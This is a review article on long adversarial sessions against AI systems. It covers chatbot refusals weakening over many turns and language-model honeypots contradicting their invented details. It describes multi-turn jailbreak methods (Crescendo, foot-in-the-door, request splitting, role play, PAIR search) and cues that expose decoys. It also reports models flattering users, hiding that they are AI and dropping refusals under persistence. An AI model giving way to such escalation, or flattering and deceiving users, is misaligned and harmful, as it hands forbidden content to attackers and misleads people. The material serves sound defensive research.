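# Long attack sessions against AI defenders: worn-down refusals and contradictory fabrications

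## Long attack sessions and the two ways a defender fails

In a long attack session, an attacker keeps sending messages to an AI system and uses each answer to choose the next message. The system may be a chatbot with rules about what it must not help with, or a decoy, which is a fake server that a company runs to keep intruders busy and watch them work. A language model writes the decoy's replies. The *defender* is the AI system under attack, together with the filters and software around it. A *session* is one continuous exchange between an attacker and a defender, and a *turn* is one message from the attacker plus the answer to it.

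Persistence takes little effort when the attacker is a program. ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing computer systems by attacking them, appeared on GitHub in July 2026. Its operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. By November, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft had seen both state-sponsored and criminal groups using it. One of them, Storm-0940, made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts in one round of password guessing. A login page rejects a wrong password the same way every time, but a language model is not guaranteed to keep refusing a request it refused at first.

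### What the model receives at each turn

A language model takes in a text and writes a continuation, and it retains nothing of the session between answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the same default for the Claude models, with the developer's software sending the full history again with every request. The conversation is therefore a growing document that the model processes from the top each time.

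The *context* is the text that the model receives when it writes its next answer. It starts with the operator's instructions, which set the rules or the role, followed by the attacker's earlier messages with the model's replies, and then the new message. At turn 30, the model receives the instructions, 29 earlier messages, 29 replies, and the 30th message.

Vendors also sell software that stores the conversation history for the developer. OpenAI can store a conversation as an object with a lasting identifier, and Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a thread until five minutes after its last request. With either feature, the model still works from the old text. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens (the word fragments that models process) as input, even when the developer sends only a reference to the previous response.

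The model's earlier replies are ordinary text in its context, which matters for defence. Anthropic tells developers that they can write such replies themselves and the model will continue from them. The operator's software can therefore shorten, correct or delete the history. An attacker normally has no access to that software but does write half of the history.

The context has a maximum size, the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. When a session outgrows it, some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns first, and other software replaces them with a summary. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot", so problems can start well before the limit. A detail from early in the session can therefore have no effect on the answer even if the software hasn't removed it.

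### Refusing, and keeping a story straight

Some defenders have to keep refusing. The operator of a public chatbot forbids, say, instructions for building weapons, and the attacker is after exactly those. A *jailbreak* is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. The right answer to a forbidden request is the same at turn 50 as at turn 1, and the defender mostly needs no memory to give it. (The exception is a request that the attacker has cut into harmless-looking pieces and spread over several turns.)

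Other defenders have to keep a false story consistent. A *honeypot* is a decoy system built to attract, occupy and observe attackers. When a language model plays the server, it must make up file names, user accounts, the amount of free disk space and whatever else the attacker asks about. Each of these is a *fabrication*, a false detail that the defender invents to mislead an attacker. Most of the model's job is remembering what it has already made up, because every new fabrication has to fit the old ones.

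The first kind of defender fails by *erosion*, meaning it follows its rules less reliably as the session goes on. The second fails by *contradiction*, meaning it makes two statements in one session, or about one supposed system, that cannot both be true.

Anyone can detect erosion by checking a single answer against the rules, but detecting a contradiction requires comparing two answers. A filter that examines answers one at a time may stop a weapon recipe at turn 40, yet it will pass both halves of a contradiction because neither is objectionable. Erosion also does damage that can't be undone, since the attacker keeps the forbidden content. A contradiction gives the attacker a reason to think the server is fake, and they may then leave or watch more closely.

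A single system can fail in both ways. *LLMHoney* (2025) presents a honeypot for SSH, the usual protocol for controlling a remote machine with typed commands. Its instructions forbid the model to reveal itself or to respond as anything other than a Linux command line. An attacker can wear down this defender by persuading the model to drop that role, without catching it in a single inconsistency. Some chat systems answer a detected attack with *misdirection*, a harmless reply that looks like success, and must then keep their later replies consistent with the deception.

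### A backup file that does not fit

A decoy server might offer an attacker a command line. At turn 4, the attacker lists a directory and finds a 2 GB backup file. The attacker then looks at some configuration files and the list of users. At turn 30, the attacker asks how full the disk is, and the server reports 1 GB in use. Each answer is plausible on its own, but they contradict each other because the backup file alone is larger than the total reported in use.

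The mismatch is a contradiction only if the backup at turn 17 was an ordinary file on that disk and nobody has deleted it since. A sparse file has long empty stretches that take up no room on the disk, so its stated size can exceed the space it occupies. Red Hat's *What is a sparse file, and can they be identified?* shows a real Linux system with a 40 GB file on a disk that has 9.8 GB in use. An attacker who notices the mismatch therefore has reason to be suspicious and can settle the question with a few more commands. If the defender's own checking software ignored these conditions, it would raise alarms over things that real servers do.

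### Why more turns help the attacker

A longer session helps the attacker even if a refusing defender's error rate stays constant, because the attacker needs only one success. If the defender slips on 1% of turns, independently each time, the chance of at least one slip in *n* turns is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 26% after 30 turns and 63% after 100.

Erosion adds to this by raising the error rate as the session goes on. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), safe answers fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% at the fifty-first. Salmani and Lewis point out that adversarial requests, partial concessions and unsafe answers all stay in the context and may influence later replies. The model is then continuing a text in which the defender has already half agreed. They do not claim that length alone is the cause, because the number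 of turns, the attacker's accumulated messages and the defender's earlier answers all grew together in their experiments.

A defender telling a false story has to keep every pair of its claims consistent. After *n* claims there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 after four claims and 435 after thirty. The count overstates the danger, since most pairs cannot conflict (a file's size and a user's name, for example), but it shows why the thirtieth invention is harder than the fourth. The attacker also chooses the questions and can ask for the same fact in a different way, as with the file listing and the disk report.

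A defender that keeps no session history may contradict itself as early as the second turn. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) presents a decoy for LDAP, a protocol for looking up users and machines in an organisation's directory. The decoy kept no history, so the same query sent twice could return different results. Sending the history with each query fixes this but introduces another failure that grows with the history.

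Attackers can also speed up that growth. In the tests of *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for evaluating decoy web servers, the attacking agents could write a short script that sent a whole set of requests, while the honeypot handled each one in a separate call to its model and added it to the context. (The decoys were still cheaper to run than the attacking agents, on average.)

A chatbot operator can cut off a persistent attacker and lose very little, but a decoy has to keep its attacker engaged to do its job. In the *Honeyval* tests, honeypots backed by a language model held attackers for about 2.6 times as many requests as simple rule-based ones. That counts as success, but it also means the honeypot must keep about 2.6 times as many answers consistent with each other.

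### Types of honeypot

Honeypots are much older than language models. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the overlap between the two, traces honeypots back to at least the 1980s and gives them two purposes. They occupy attackers who would otherwise be attacking a real machine, and they help defenders learn sooner how attackers operate.

Honeypots are traditionally classified by how much of the system is real. A *low-interaction* honeypot is almost entirely simulated. It is quick to set up and puts the surrounding network at little risk, but it has few functions and is easy to recognise. A *medium-interaction* honeypot, such as the popular open-source SSH decoy Cowrie, has some working parts under restrictions. A *high-interaction* honeypot is generally a real system. It is the most convincing and most expensive type, and an intruder who takes control of it has a real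 machine to misuse. Designers of language-model honeypots hope to get the realism of a high-interaction system with the risk and effort of a low-interaction one.

Honeypot types differ in how they come to contradict themselves. A high-interaction honeypot takes its disk report from an actual disk, so it cannot invent a mismatch like the 2 GB file and the 1 GB total. Cowrie keeps a fake file system throughout the session, so a file the attacker creates is still there later. Conventional decoys can be exposed by mismatches, such as one small household device that appears to run several different databases, but somebody configured that mistake in advance and every visitor sees the same one. Their typical weakness is that their responses are too alike. Bridges and colleagues cite a project that found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet with 20 signatures of default responses. A language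 model avoids this by making up its answers as it goes, which is also why its answer at turn 30 can contradict its answer at turn 4.

### Three kinds of attacker

How much a contradiction matters depends on who is attacking. Bridges and colleagues sort attackers into scripted bots, AI agents and skilled humans.

Scripted bots run fixed sequences of commands in high volume and make up nearly all the traffic that honeypots receive. In one deployment that the survey cites, 99.2% of activity was simple scanning. A script doesn't compare the disk report with the file listing, so contradictions between the two go undetected. Bridges and colleagues think using a language model against scripted bots is probably a waste of money.

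Skilled humans are at the other extreme, and for them the survey recommends high-interaction systems. They can open a text editor, or download a program and run it, and a simulated server handles both badly or not at all. A human who sees a download reported as successful without any network traffic can tell that the server is simulated, even if its disk reports are consistent.

That leaves the AI agents, which can reason about what they find, use tools and change plan during the attack. Bridges and colleagues argue that language-model honeypots should target these agents, and conjecture that the honeypots must be highly believable and consistent to fool them. Later evidence is mixed. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) supports the conjecture in principle, because an agent can treat signs of deception as a reason to reconsider the target, whereas a fixed attack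 sequence may carry on with a decoy once it has started. In practice, many current agents seem less careful. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in November 2026 that such tools "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find, though it expected that this might change, Help Net Security reported. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) records five runs in which ARTEX labelled one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as genuine.

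The same categories apply to attacks on a defender that must refuse, although the survey was not written with them in mind. A script can replay a list of known jailbreaks, a person can improvise, and an agent can improvise without tiring. In Salmani and Lewis's experiments, a second copy of the model under test, given different instructions, played the persistent user.

### Four countermeasures

A *state record* stores what the defender has claimed and what has changed, separately from the model's free text. In the honeypot framework *HydraPoT* (2026), for example, all the responders share a dictionary of files, users and services. *Contradiction monitoring* checks each new answer against earlier claims, before or after the defender sends it. A *context reset* removes some or all earlier turns from the model's input. *Rotation* changes the model, instructions, persona or decoy that faces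 the attacker.

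## How refusals weaken as a conversation grows longer

Most published safety tests grade a model's answer to one harmful prompt, and tests with several turns usually stop after three to ten. Studies of attacks often stop sooner, because the attacker quits after getting the forbidden content. Salmani and Lewis continued every conversation past the first unsafe reply and graded each reply, so their results show how a model's reliability changes as the conversation gets longer.

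### Safe replies over a long conversation

Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each model faced two harmful objectives: to get specialised medical advice that should come from a professional, such as medication doses, and to get dangerous information about building weapons. The copy of the model that played the user was told to keep pursuing the objective, and it relied on persistence, without coded text, invented characters or other known jailbreak tricks. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

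The opening prompt is at depth 0 and each later message adds one, so the model's replies are at odd depths. The sixth reply is at depth 11, and the fifty-first is at depth 101.

In the short experiment, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening prompt, the simulated user wrote two alternative follow-ups to each reply, and so on down to depth 11. This produced a complete tree of 2,048 conversations, and Salmani and Lewis built ten such trees for each model and objective. Because the number of branches doubles at every level, a complete tree to depth 101 would be too large to build, so for the long experiment they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and objective.

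The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 4 labelled safe.

| Model | Objective | 1st reply | 6th reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
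| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In all six rows, safety starts to fall around depth 3 or 4, which is the second reply, and about 70% of the total fall has happened by the sixth. The decline then continues more slowly. All three models stayed safer on weapons than on medical advice.

Two prompts are enough to show that refusals weaken, but not how common this is across harmful requests. The models are small, and Salmani and Lewis tested them without the filters a commercial operator would add. One classifier produced all the labels. Another judge might label a half-refusal or indirect medical advice differently, and a judge that reads the whole conversation may be influenced by its increasingly hostile tone. Some of the measured fall in refusals could therefore come from the judge rather than the model.

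The starting rates are also uncertain, because each tree has only two opening replies and ten trees give just 20 for each row. Even if all 20 are safe, the true rate could be as low as about 86%, at 95% confidence. A fall to 61% or lower is well outside that uncertainty, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Repeated chances

A long session gives an attacker more chances to succeed, even if refusals don't weaken. If 5% of the model's replies to a harmful request are unsafe and this rate stays constant, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

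Research on attacks usually reports the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden content or action. An attack counts as a success if any of its attempts works, so this rate rises with the number of attempts. To measure erosion, researchers instead need the share of replies that are unsafe at a given point in the conversation. In the example, that share would be 5% at both the first reply and the fiftieth.

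Salmani and Lewis measured this second number and found that it changed a great deal. Gemma's rate of safe replies to the medical objective fell from 85% to 15%. Repeated chances cannot explain this drop, because under a constant rate the figure would have stayed at 85%.

The falling share has several possible explanations. Each refusal might be slightly less reliable than the one before, or the risk of a first concession might stay constant while conversations rarely recover from one, so that unsafe conversations accumulate. The Llama figures for weapons (100%, 61%, 44%) allow a rough check. If no conversation ever recovered, about 9% of the still-safe conversations must have turned unsafe at each reply up to the sixth, but less than 1% at each reply after that. That falling risk fits neither explanation, but it would fit a mixture in which some conversations turn unsafe quickly and others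 rarely do. Conversations that turn unsafe and then recover could also produce the same totals. Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations also measure the time to the first unsafe reply and the recovery after partial compliance, which would help distinguish these explanations.

### Attacks that build on earlier turns

Deliberate multi-turn jailbreaks do more than repeat a demand. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, starts with questions that look harmless, refers back to the model's own answers and moves in small steps towards the forbidden content. FITD, short for "foot in the door", gets the model to agree to a minor request and then escalates. Other attacks split a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless separately, or ask the model to play a character who would comply. Attackers can also use a program that tries several ways of continuing the conversation,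 drops those that meet a refusal and uses the model's last answer to write the next message.

Multi-turn attacks work well, but their success rates are poor evidence that refusals weaken as a conversation grows longer. *M2S* (2025) recounts that human attackers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests, while automated single-prompt attacks on strong defences had single-digit success rates. That comparison changed the attacker as well as the number of turns, so the longer conversations may not account for the whole gap.

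*AutoAdv* (2025) presents an automated attacker that succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. The paper suggests that long interactions erode a model's defences, but the result doesn't demonstrate this, because repeated attempts would raise the success rate even without erosion. Five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed 88% of the time. Five fresh attempts at a real request would probably succeed less often than that, because some requests are harder than others and keep failing, so erosion may still explain part of the increase.

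In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks on two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B. One was the original, and the other had been hardened with "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original and 54.2% against the hardened version. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks.

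The gap between the 3.8% and 54.2% success rates cannot by itself show whether the conversation weakened the model, because each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and ten backtracks (a backtrack discards a turn that met a refusal and tries another). Twenty independent attempts, each with a 3.8% chance of success, would give a 54% chance of at least one success. The close match is partly luck, since many Crescendo turns ask for nothing forbidden and are not real attempts.

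A fairer comparison gives every method the same number of tries. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks, limited each method to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Some methods depended heavily on a larger budget, but Crescendo and FITD, which escalate gradually, were comparatively stable. This suggests that gradual escalation helps attackers beyond giving them extra attempts.

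*MultiBreak* (2026) also found that prompts which seemed benign individually became effective jailbreaks in sequence. Its multi-turn conversations exposed more weaknesses than single adversarial prompts with the same harmful aims. However, the single prompts came from a different attack generator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation length.

### Gradual escalation

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's *representations*, the numbers it computes internally for each token of text, to find out what the earlier turns do. They recorded these for 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful examples, each a single request with its answer, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time on examples it had not seen.

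They then took the final harmful answers from five successful Crescendo attacks. They fed each answer, unchanged, back to the model with only the last turn before it, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. They counted how many of the answer's tokens the classifier marked as harmful based on the model's internal activations. The count tended to fall as they added turns, usually with a sharp drop between one turn and two. It rose again when they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content.

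The answer stays the same throughout this experiment, so the conversation alone changes how the model represents it, and repeated chances play no part. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that no single message in a Crescendo attack contains enough harmful content to move the model out of the state in which it handles ordinary requests. They suggest that by the last turn the model has everything it needs to write the forbidden answer but still represents that answer as benign. This would also explain why circuit breakers work less well against these attacks, since they were trained on harmful content as it appears after a single request.

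These results call for caution because they come from only five attacks, one of which did not show the sharp drop, and all five ran on one small model and its hardened version. The classifier was also trained on single exchanges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may have picked up some other difference between those and long conversations rather than harmfulness.

### Earlier concessions in the context

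Salmani and Lewis's results fit their suggestion that earlier concessions encourage later ones. As their conversations went on, the simulated user's messages generally became milder. After depth 30–40, Llama Guard labelled around half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, but the model's replies stayed less safe and kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, its replies should have become safer. Salmani and Lewis warn, however, that a message labelled safe can still pursue the harmful objective through indirect wording or a reference to something earlier.

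Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the idea more directly by masking the model's earlier replies so that they could not influence how it processed the final answer. In some attacks, the classifier then rated the final answer as more harmful, which means the earlier replies had been helping the attacker. In others, masking made much less difference, and the researchers suspect that those attacks relied mostly on the user's messages.

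Researchers also pasted the whole conversation into one user message, so that the model had no sign that it had written half of it. The results were nearly identical, so the effect came from the text being in the context rather than from the model treating it as its own words. A context reset that deletes only the defender's past replies would therefore leave much of the attack in place.

*THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) is a larger test, in medical question answering, of whether early mistakes cause later ones. It collected real exchanges in which patients asked doctors follow-up questions on an online forum. Five models answered the patients' questions, and each answer was scored from 0 to 100 against the doctor's. All five did worse as the conversations went on. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the third.

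Munnangi and Savage then replaced the models' earlier replies with the doctors' verified answers. Scores should have recovered if earlier mistakes had caused the decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 3.6 points, but three models, including GPT-5, did significantly worse than before. The researchers conclude that most of the decline came from the follow-up questions, which were harder than the opening ones. The doctors' answers were also much shorter than the models' own (about 62 words against 227–386), so the swap removed a lot of text that the models could have built on.

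After a completely wrong answer, the next answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely to be wrong as after a correct one. Mistakes may be spreading from one answer to the next, but a mix of easy and hard conversations would produce the same pattern.

None of this transfers directly to refusals, because refusing a forbidden request mostly does not require the kind of knowledge needed to answer a hard medical question. But the study shows that when messages get harder, the effect can look like damage from the conversation history. The same confusion is possible in any test where the attacker adapts.

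### Sycophancy and the loss of abstention

Language models often go along with what a user says, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy* and attribute it partly to training on human ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. A user who repeats a harmful request is also expressing a position, and a sycophantic model may eventually go along with it. Salmani and Lewis name sycophancy as a possible cause of weakening refusals but did not test this.

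Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions in stages. A model first chose between two options. The researchers then offered the wrong options one at a time and asked whether the model would keep its answer or switch. In one version, the opening options included the correct answer, and the model had to defend it. In the other, the researchers removed the correct answer, so the model had to keep choosing "None of the Above". They call this abstention, and it resembles a defender's refusal because the model must give the same "no" to each new suggestion.

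On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, average accuracy fell 16.4 points from when the models saw all the options at once. Abstention fell 32.4 points, about twice as much. Models seem much less able to stick with "none of these" than with a definite answer.

The 32.4 figure is doubtful, though, because the starting column for abstention looks like a copy of the accuracy column. The published tables list identical starting rates for the two versions, model by model, although the tasks are different. The paper also describes the small Llama model as abstaining more often than the large one when it sees all the options together, but the table shows the reverse. The final rates do not depend on the starting column. At the end of the conversation, models still held the correct answer 41.0% of the time and the correct abstention 25.0% of the time. But Guo and colleagues report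 that several models abstained at or below chance before any conversation began, so part of this 16-point gap probably existed from the start.

The score is also cumulative. A model that switches once gets zero for that question from then on, so every extra suggestion is another chance to fail. The score would fall even if the risk of switching stayed the same at each turn, and Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to risk compounding over turns. Their result shows that an abstaining model is vulnerable to repeated suggestions, but not that it becomes more vulnerable with each one.

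Their evidence on sycophancy comes from a shorter test. After a model had abstained once, the researchers suggested either the correct answer or a wrong one. On average, models accepted the correct answer 66–71% of the time and the wrong one 36–48% of the time, depending on the set of questions, so they were using some medical knowledge. However, three of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models accepted the suggestion about half the time whether it was right or wrong, which looks like going along with the user regardless of content. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted a wrong suggestion only 4–21% of the time.

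Larger size alone did not help the Llama models keep abstaining. The 8-billion-parameter model kept abstaining through the licensing-style questions 52.6% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

These were polite suggestions about medical facts, not attempts to extract anything dangerous. A model might easily abandon the answer "none of these" and still refuse to help with weapons, which its developers specifically trained it to do. The comparison makes sycophancy a plausible cause of weakening refusals, but none of these studies tested whether removing sycophancy from a model makes its refusals last longer.

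### Uneven attention over a long text

The loss of recall over long contexts could also affect the operator's rules, which may influence the model's next answer less after 40 turns of argument than they did at the start. Salmani and Lewis list this as another possible cause but did not test it either.

The timing of the decline counts against uneven attention as the main explanation. Safety started to fall at the second reply, and most of the loss came within six replies. Six replies is a short conversation for these models, so the early loss must come from something else. Uneven attention could still contribute to the slow decline afterwards.

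A direct test would put the same forbidden request at the end of two equally long conversations, one full of adversarial messages and the other full of harmless chat. If refusals also weakened after the harmless chat, length itself would be a cause.

### Persona drift

Developers train a language model to respond as a helpful assistant that declines harmful requests, but the underlying model can imitate many other characters. *Persona drift* is a gradual move away from the assistant character during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift in Llama-2-70B within just eight rounds of the model talking to a copy of itself.

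In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models of 27–70 billion parameters while the models played 275 different characters and while they behaved normally. The average difference between the two sets of recordings gave a direction, which they called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close it is to its usual character at any moment.

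They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their normal character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about the nature of AI, even though nobody was attempting a jailbreak.

Drift matters for safety because a model that has left its usual character is more likely to comply with harmful requests. In a two-turn test, Lu and colleagues gave a model roles that placed it at different points on the axis, then asked a harmful question. Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

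Lu and colleagues also limited how far the model's internal activity could move from the assistant end. Harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, without a loss of performance on four standard tests. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but most of it comes from single role-play prompts. For long conversations, they offer only case studies.

They also found that the content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well, accounting for 53–77% of the variation, but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly, at about 10%. The models responded to the user's current message rather than drifting further with each turn, so a return to ordinary topics should bring them back.

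This seems to conflict with Salmani and Lewis, whose models kept getting worse while the user's messages grew milder. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. Lu and colleagues used the full meaning of each message, but Salmani and Lewis had only a safe or unsafe label, and a mild "go on" can amount to a harmful request if earlier turns have spelled it out. Lu and colleagues also point out that each user message depends on the conversation before it. Persona drift could then explain some of the failures in emotional or role-playing conversations, but it is a weaker explanation for a model that gives in to simple persistence.

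### Tests on current frontier models

Most of these experiments used models that are small or more than a year old. The evidence on newer models mainly concerns social behaviour, not jailbreaks. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI and two groups of researchers for the observation that harmful social behaviour becomes more common as conversations grow longer. Its own benchmark, which includes four models released in September 2026, checks whether models break rules against behaviour such as flattering the user or hiding that they are AI systems.

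They compared replies to opening messages with replies throughout 229 real conversations of two to five turns. All 15 models tested in both settings broke at least one rule in a larger share of the conversations than of the opening messages. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest rates, at 13.8% of checks on opening messages and 20.1% in conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from 19.2% to 24.0%.

Repeated chances to fail are enough to account for these increases. A check counted as failed if any of the model's replies in the conversation broke the rule. If Grok gave two independent replies, each failing at its opening rate, 26% of checks would fail, more than the 20.1% that Huang and colleagues measured, and some conversations had five replies. This calculation doesn't rule out erosion, because the two sets of messages are different and replies within a conversation are not independent. The design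 also excludes one possible cause of erosion, the accumulation of a model's own concessions, because the models received the original conversations with ChatGPT's replies.

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, avoided the problem of repeated chances by scoring each reply separately. An AI model played a child aged 7–11 whose innocent-sounding follow-ups gradually pushed for explanations unsuitable for that age. Reply quality dropped by up to 0.959 points on a scale from 1 to 5. As with Crescendo, the requests became harder as the conversation went on, so the drop reflects both the harder requests and the tested model's decline.

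Models that behaved well on the opening message did not always behave as well in the rest of the conversation. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in conversations. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, ranked fourth on opening messages and fifth in conversations.

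## Defences that answer attackers with invented details

Some researchers use misdirection instead of trying to make refusals last longer. When the chatbot detects an attack, it replies with invented details so that the attack seems to have worked. The attacker then learns less from each turn, but the chatbot, like a decoy server, has to keep its false story consistent.

### How refusals help an automated attacker

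An automated jailbreak searches for a prompt that works. In PAIR, a widely used example, one language model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and another model scores the answer. The first model then uses the score to write a better prompt. The *attacker's judge* is the model or person that decides whether an answer was a success.

Models tend to word their refusals in similar ways, so the attacker's judge recognises them easily. The attacker therefore learns reliably and with little effort that an attempt has failed, and can try something else. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, argue that this feedback can bring the attacker's chance of success close to certainty as the number of attempts grows. An invented answer that the judge accepts as a success makes the feedback unreliable. The attacking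 program then either stops without having succeeded or continues from a prompt that never worked.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, offer some evidence that attacks improve after refusals. They ran PAIR against a chatbot with an input filter, which screens the user's messages. Among the attacks that eventually succeeded, 12% did so at the first attempt, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and all by the fifth. The last figure means little because the count excludes attacks that failed. But 64% of the successes came at the fourth or fifth attempt, so the prompts seem to have improved. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the first would have produced at least as many successes as any later one. Zhao and colleagues credit the refusals for the improvement, though they did not run the same attack with the refusals hidden.

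### ProAct: ending the search early

Zhao and colleagues built ProAct to make attacking programs stop too soon. It starts work after the protected model has written its reply.

1. A language model checks whether the reply is a refusal. If it is not, the user receives it unchanged. If it is, the checking model summarises the topic of the request in a few words.
2. Another model writes a fake answer on that topic. It works from the summary and never receives the original request, which makes it less likely to write something harmful. A typical fake promises instructions and then gives a meaningless string of emoji or code characters that supposedly contains them.
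3. A stand-in for the attacker's judge decides whether the fake looks harmful and on topic. If it is not fooled, it gives its reasons and the writer revises the fake. The loop ends when the stand-in accepts an answer or the allowed attempts run out, in which case the user gets the last version.

A defender that refuses has to catch every attempt, whereas ProAct may need to catch only one if the attacking program then stops. On one set of harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues attributed roughly 70% of the successful defences to a fake that fooled the attacker's judge into stopping.

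The tests of ProAct covered six models, four attack programs and four sets of harmful requests. Averaged over the models and request sets, ProAct cut PAIR's success rate from 34% to under 1%. It cut the rate for X-Teaming, which attacks through a whole conversation, from 85% to 42%. One likely reason for the difference is that ProAct acts only after a refusal, and an attack that escalates gradually may provoke few refusals. Other defences can help by triggering ProAct themselves. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, a filter on the model's output let through 8–26% of X-Teaming attacks. When ProAct also answered whatever the filter caught, 0–2% got through.

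GPT-4.1-mini ran the attacks, judged them for the attacker and served as ProAct's stand-in judge, so a fake that fooled the stand-in was likely to fool the attacker too. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by showing 100 fakes to a judge running on GPT-5, a stronger model. It was apparently fooled as well, giving them an average of 4.52 out of 5 for complying with the harmful request. The success rates are also uncertain because they come from the attacking programs' own reports. A fooled program would report a success, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they separated real successes from fake ones.

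A person who decoded one of the strings would find nonsense. ProAct has little protection against this, but it also has little to keep consistent, because one fake is supposed to end the session. Zhao and colleagues describe no record of earlier fakes that would help a second one match the first.

### HoneyTrap: keeping the attacker talking

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, take the opposite approach and try to prolong the session, so that the attacker spends time and computing power on useless answers. Their system has four agents, which are language models with different instructions:

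- The Threat Interceptor estimates how likely it is that the user is malicious. It slows down suspicious conversations with a short delay and a vague reply.
- The Misdirection Controller writes long, technical-sounding replies that are meant to convince the attacker that the jailbreak is about to work.
- The Forensic Tracker logs the attacker's messages and reports the apparent strategy and the stage of the attack.
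- The System Harmonizer combines the output of the other agents and decides how strongly to respond.

The system gives more deceptive answers as its estimate of the probability that the user is malicious rises. In one example, the user asks whether politicians should be accountable, then whether someone should investigate leaders for substance abuse, and then whether history offers lessons about impaired leaders. The estimate rises from 0.09 to 0.34 to 0.55. The user eventually wants a defamatory article about a US president.

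The Misdirection Controller also keeps a "deception history", a log of earlier exchanges that it uses when writing the next reply. The log resembles a state record but stores past conversation rather than a list of claims. Li and colleagues describe no step that compares a new reply with the old ones. The System Harmonizer reviews the other agents' replies, but its instructions are about making the attacker feel close to success.

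Li and colleagues assembled 100 adversarial and 100 benign test dialogues of 3–10 turns each. The adversarial dialogues start harmlessly and escalate, using seven strategies such as role play and flawed arguments. A judge based on GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), with 2 used for misleading replies. The table compares HoneyTrap with the best of four other defences on each measure.

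| Model | Attack success, HoneyTrap | Attack success, best alternative | Mislead rate, HoneyTrap | Mislead rate, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.53 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4 | 0.057 | 0.118 | 0.59 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.54 | 0.286 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.094 | 0.264 | 0.67 | 0.320 |

### What HoneyTrap's metrics measure

A dialogue counts as a successful attack if at least one reply scores 4 or more. It counts as misled if at least one reply scores exactly 2, even in a ten-turn dialogue. A dialogue can count as both, for example if the defender misleads the attacker at turn 3 and gives up the forbidden content at turn 8.

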